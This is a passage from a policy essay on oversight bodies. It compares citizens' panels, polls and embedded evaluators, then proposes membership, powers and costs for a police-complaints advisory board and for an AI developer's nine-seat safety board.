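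Citizens' panels are better suited to questions of value. Organisers choose members of the public by lottery, give them time to hear from witnesses on several sides, and ask them for recommendations. A panel could consider when an AI developer should report a user's conversations to the police, a question that divides affected people. A panel would be a poor way to find out why caseworkers lose letters. The lottery corrects for some groups being better organised than others, but whoever writes the question and picks the witnesses still has a lot of influence.

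Opinion polls are cheaper but much cruder. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development. Austin uses it to argue that a few executives and officials have substituted their own preferences for the public's. The poll is good evidence of a general wish for caution, but a board could not use it to decide whether a particular model was ready.

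For AI developers, the most important recent idea is the embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), but OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research lasts only four months.

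The worst problem of a developer's safety board is that it learns nearly everything from management. Embedded evaluators could solve this, because they could tell the board about a test that went badly even if no executive mentioned it. But they would still be specialists examining systems, and a family whose son had confided in a chatbot would have no more contact with the company than before. Evaluators therefore complement affected-side members but do not replace them.

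### A complaints board of fifteen

The IPCC's board could have kept its fifteen seats and been much more useful. One possible distribution follows.

| Seats | Who holds them | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Complainants' side: a bereaved families' group, complainants' lawyers, an advice charity, and two people who have made a complaint or an appeal | The three organisations choose their own members; an ombudsman from another field recruits the other two by open advertisement |
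| 5 | Overseen side: chief officers, the Police Federation, the National Black Police Association, police staff, and customs and immigration officers | Their own organisations |
| 2 | Prosecutors and police inspectors | Their own organisations |
| 3 | Independent members: a chair, a statistician, and an investigator with no police background | A parliamentary committee approves the chair; open competition fills the other places |

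The complaints body and the Home Office would attend to answer questions but would not have seats. The Superintendents' Association, which liked the old board, would lose its seat, as would the Metropolitan Police and the police authorities. Their absence would be a real drawback, which the board could reduce by inviting them when a subject concerned them.

The board would remain advisory, because commissioners have to decide individual cases without lobbying from either side. Any three members could put a subject on the agenda or get a written answer within 60 days. Every working group would include someone from the complainants' side. The board could order a random review of closed cases and publish the result. Removing a member would require a hearing, a two-thirds vote of that member's side, and a two-thirds vote of the rest of the board.

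The costs below are rough estimates, meant only to show the scale. Police and public bodies would go on paying their own delegates.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for eight complainant-side and independent members | 20 days each at £350 a day | £56,000 |
| Research | One analyst working for the complainants' side | £60,000 |
| Survey of everyone whose case closes | Outside contractor | £50,000 |
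| Review of 60 random cases | Two days each at £500 a day | £60,000 |
| Travel and publication | | £14,000 |
| Total | | £240,000 |

That is less than 1 per cent of the £32.2 million the IPCC spent in 2007–08. The analyst and the case reviews make up half of the smaller sum and would be the hardest items to defend in a year of cuts, because nobody outside would immediately notice their loss.

### A safety board for an AI developer

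Nine seats would be enough for a developer's safety board. It needs more technical members than a police board does, and it also needs the power to delay.

| Seats | Who holds them | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent chair | The other eight members |
| 4 | Specialists in testing AI models, computer security, biological risks and accident investigation | Scientific and professional bodies nominate; the company chooses from their lists |
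| 1 | Users and their families | Consumer, mental health and families' organisations |
| 1 | Workers whose jobs AI changes | Trade unions |
| 1 | Organisations that AI agents may damage, such as hospitals and websites | Their associations |
| 1 | The public exposed to a catastrophe | A citizens' panel chooses from a list of people with relevant knowledge |

Five votes could delay a release for up to 60 days. The four affected-side members would therefore have to persuade the chair or a specialist, and the specialists would also need support from outside their group. After 60 days the company's directors could go ahead, but only if they had published a reply to the board's objections. Urgent security repairs would be exempt, because delaying them could endanger users. Any three members could demand a written answer on any subject, so the affected side could get one without anyone else's agreement.

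The embedded evaluators would report to this board as well as to management, and the company could not end their contract early without the board's consent. All nine members would see test results, complaint figures and incident reports. Staff could black out working attack instructions, and the security specialist would read the originals to check that nothing else had been removed. Members would also vote on subjects outside their own field, so the member for users would vote on cybersecurity and the security specialist on chatbots for teenagers. Dividing the subjects among them would bring back the confinement that McDonnell and Schwarcz describe.

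Paying nine members $1,500 a day for 40 days a year would cost $540,000. Three staff might cost $750,000, a survey of complainants and a research fund together $500,000, and six embedded evaluators $2.4 million. The total would be about $4.2 million a year. The company would pay for a full term in advance, into a fund it did not control.

Delay would cost far more. If a new model were likely to earn $100 million a month, postponing it by a month would defer revenue worth more than twenty times the board's yearly budget. The company would get some of that back by selling the model later, unless a competitor had taken its customers in the meantime.
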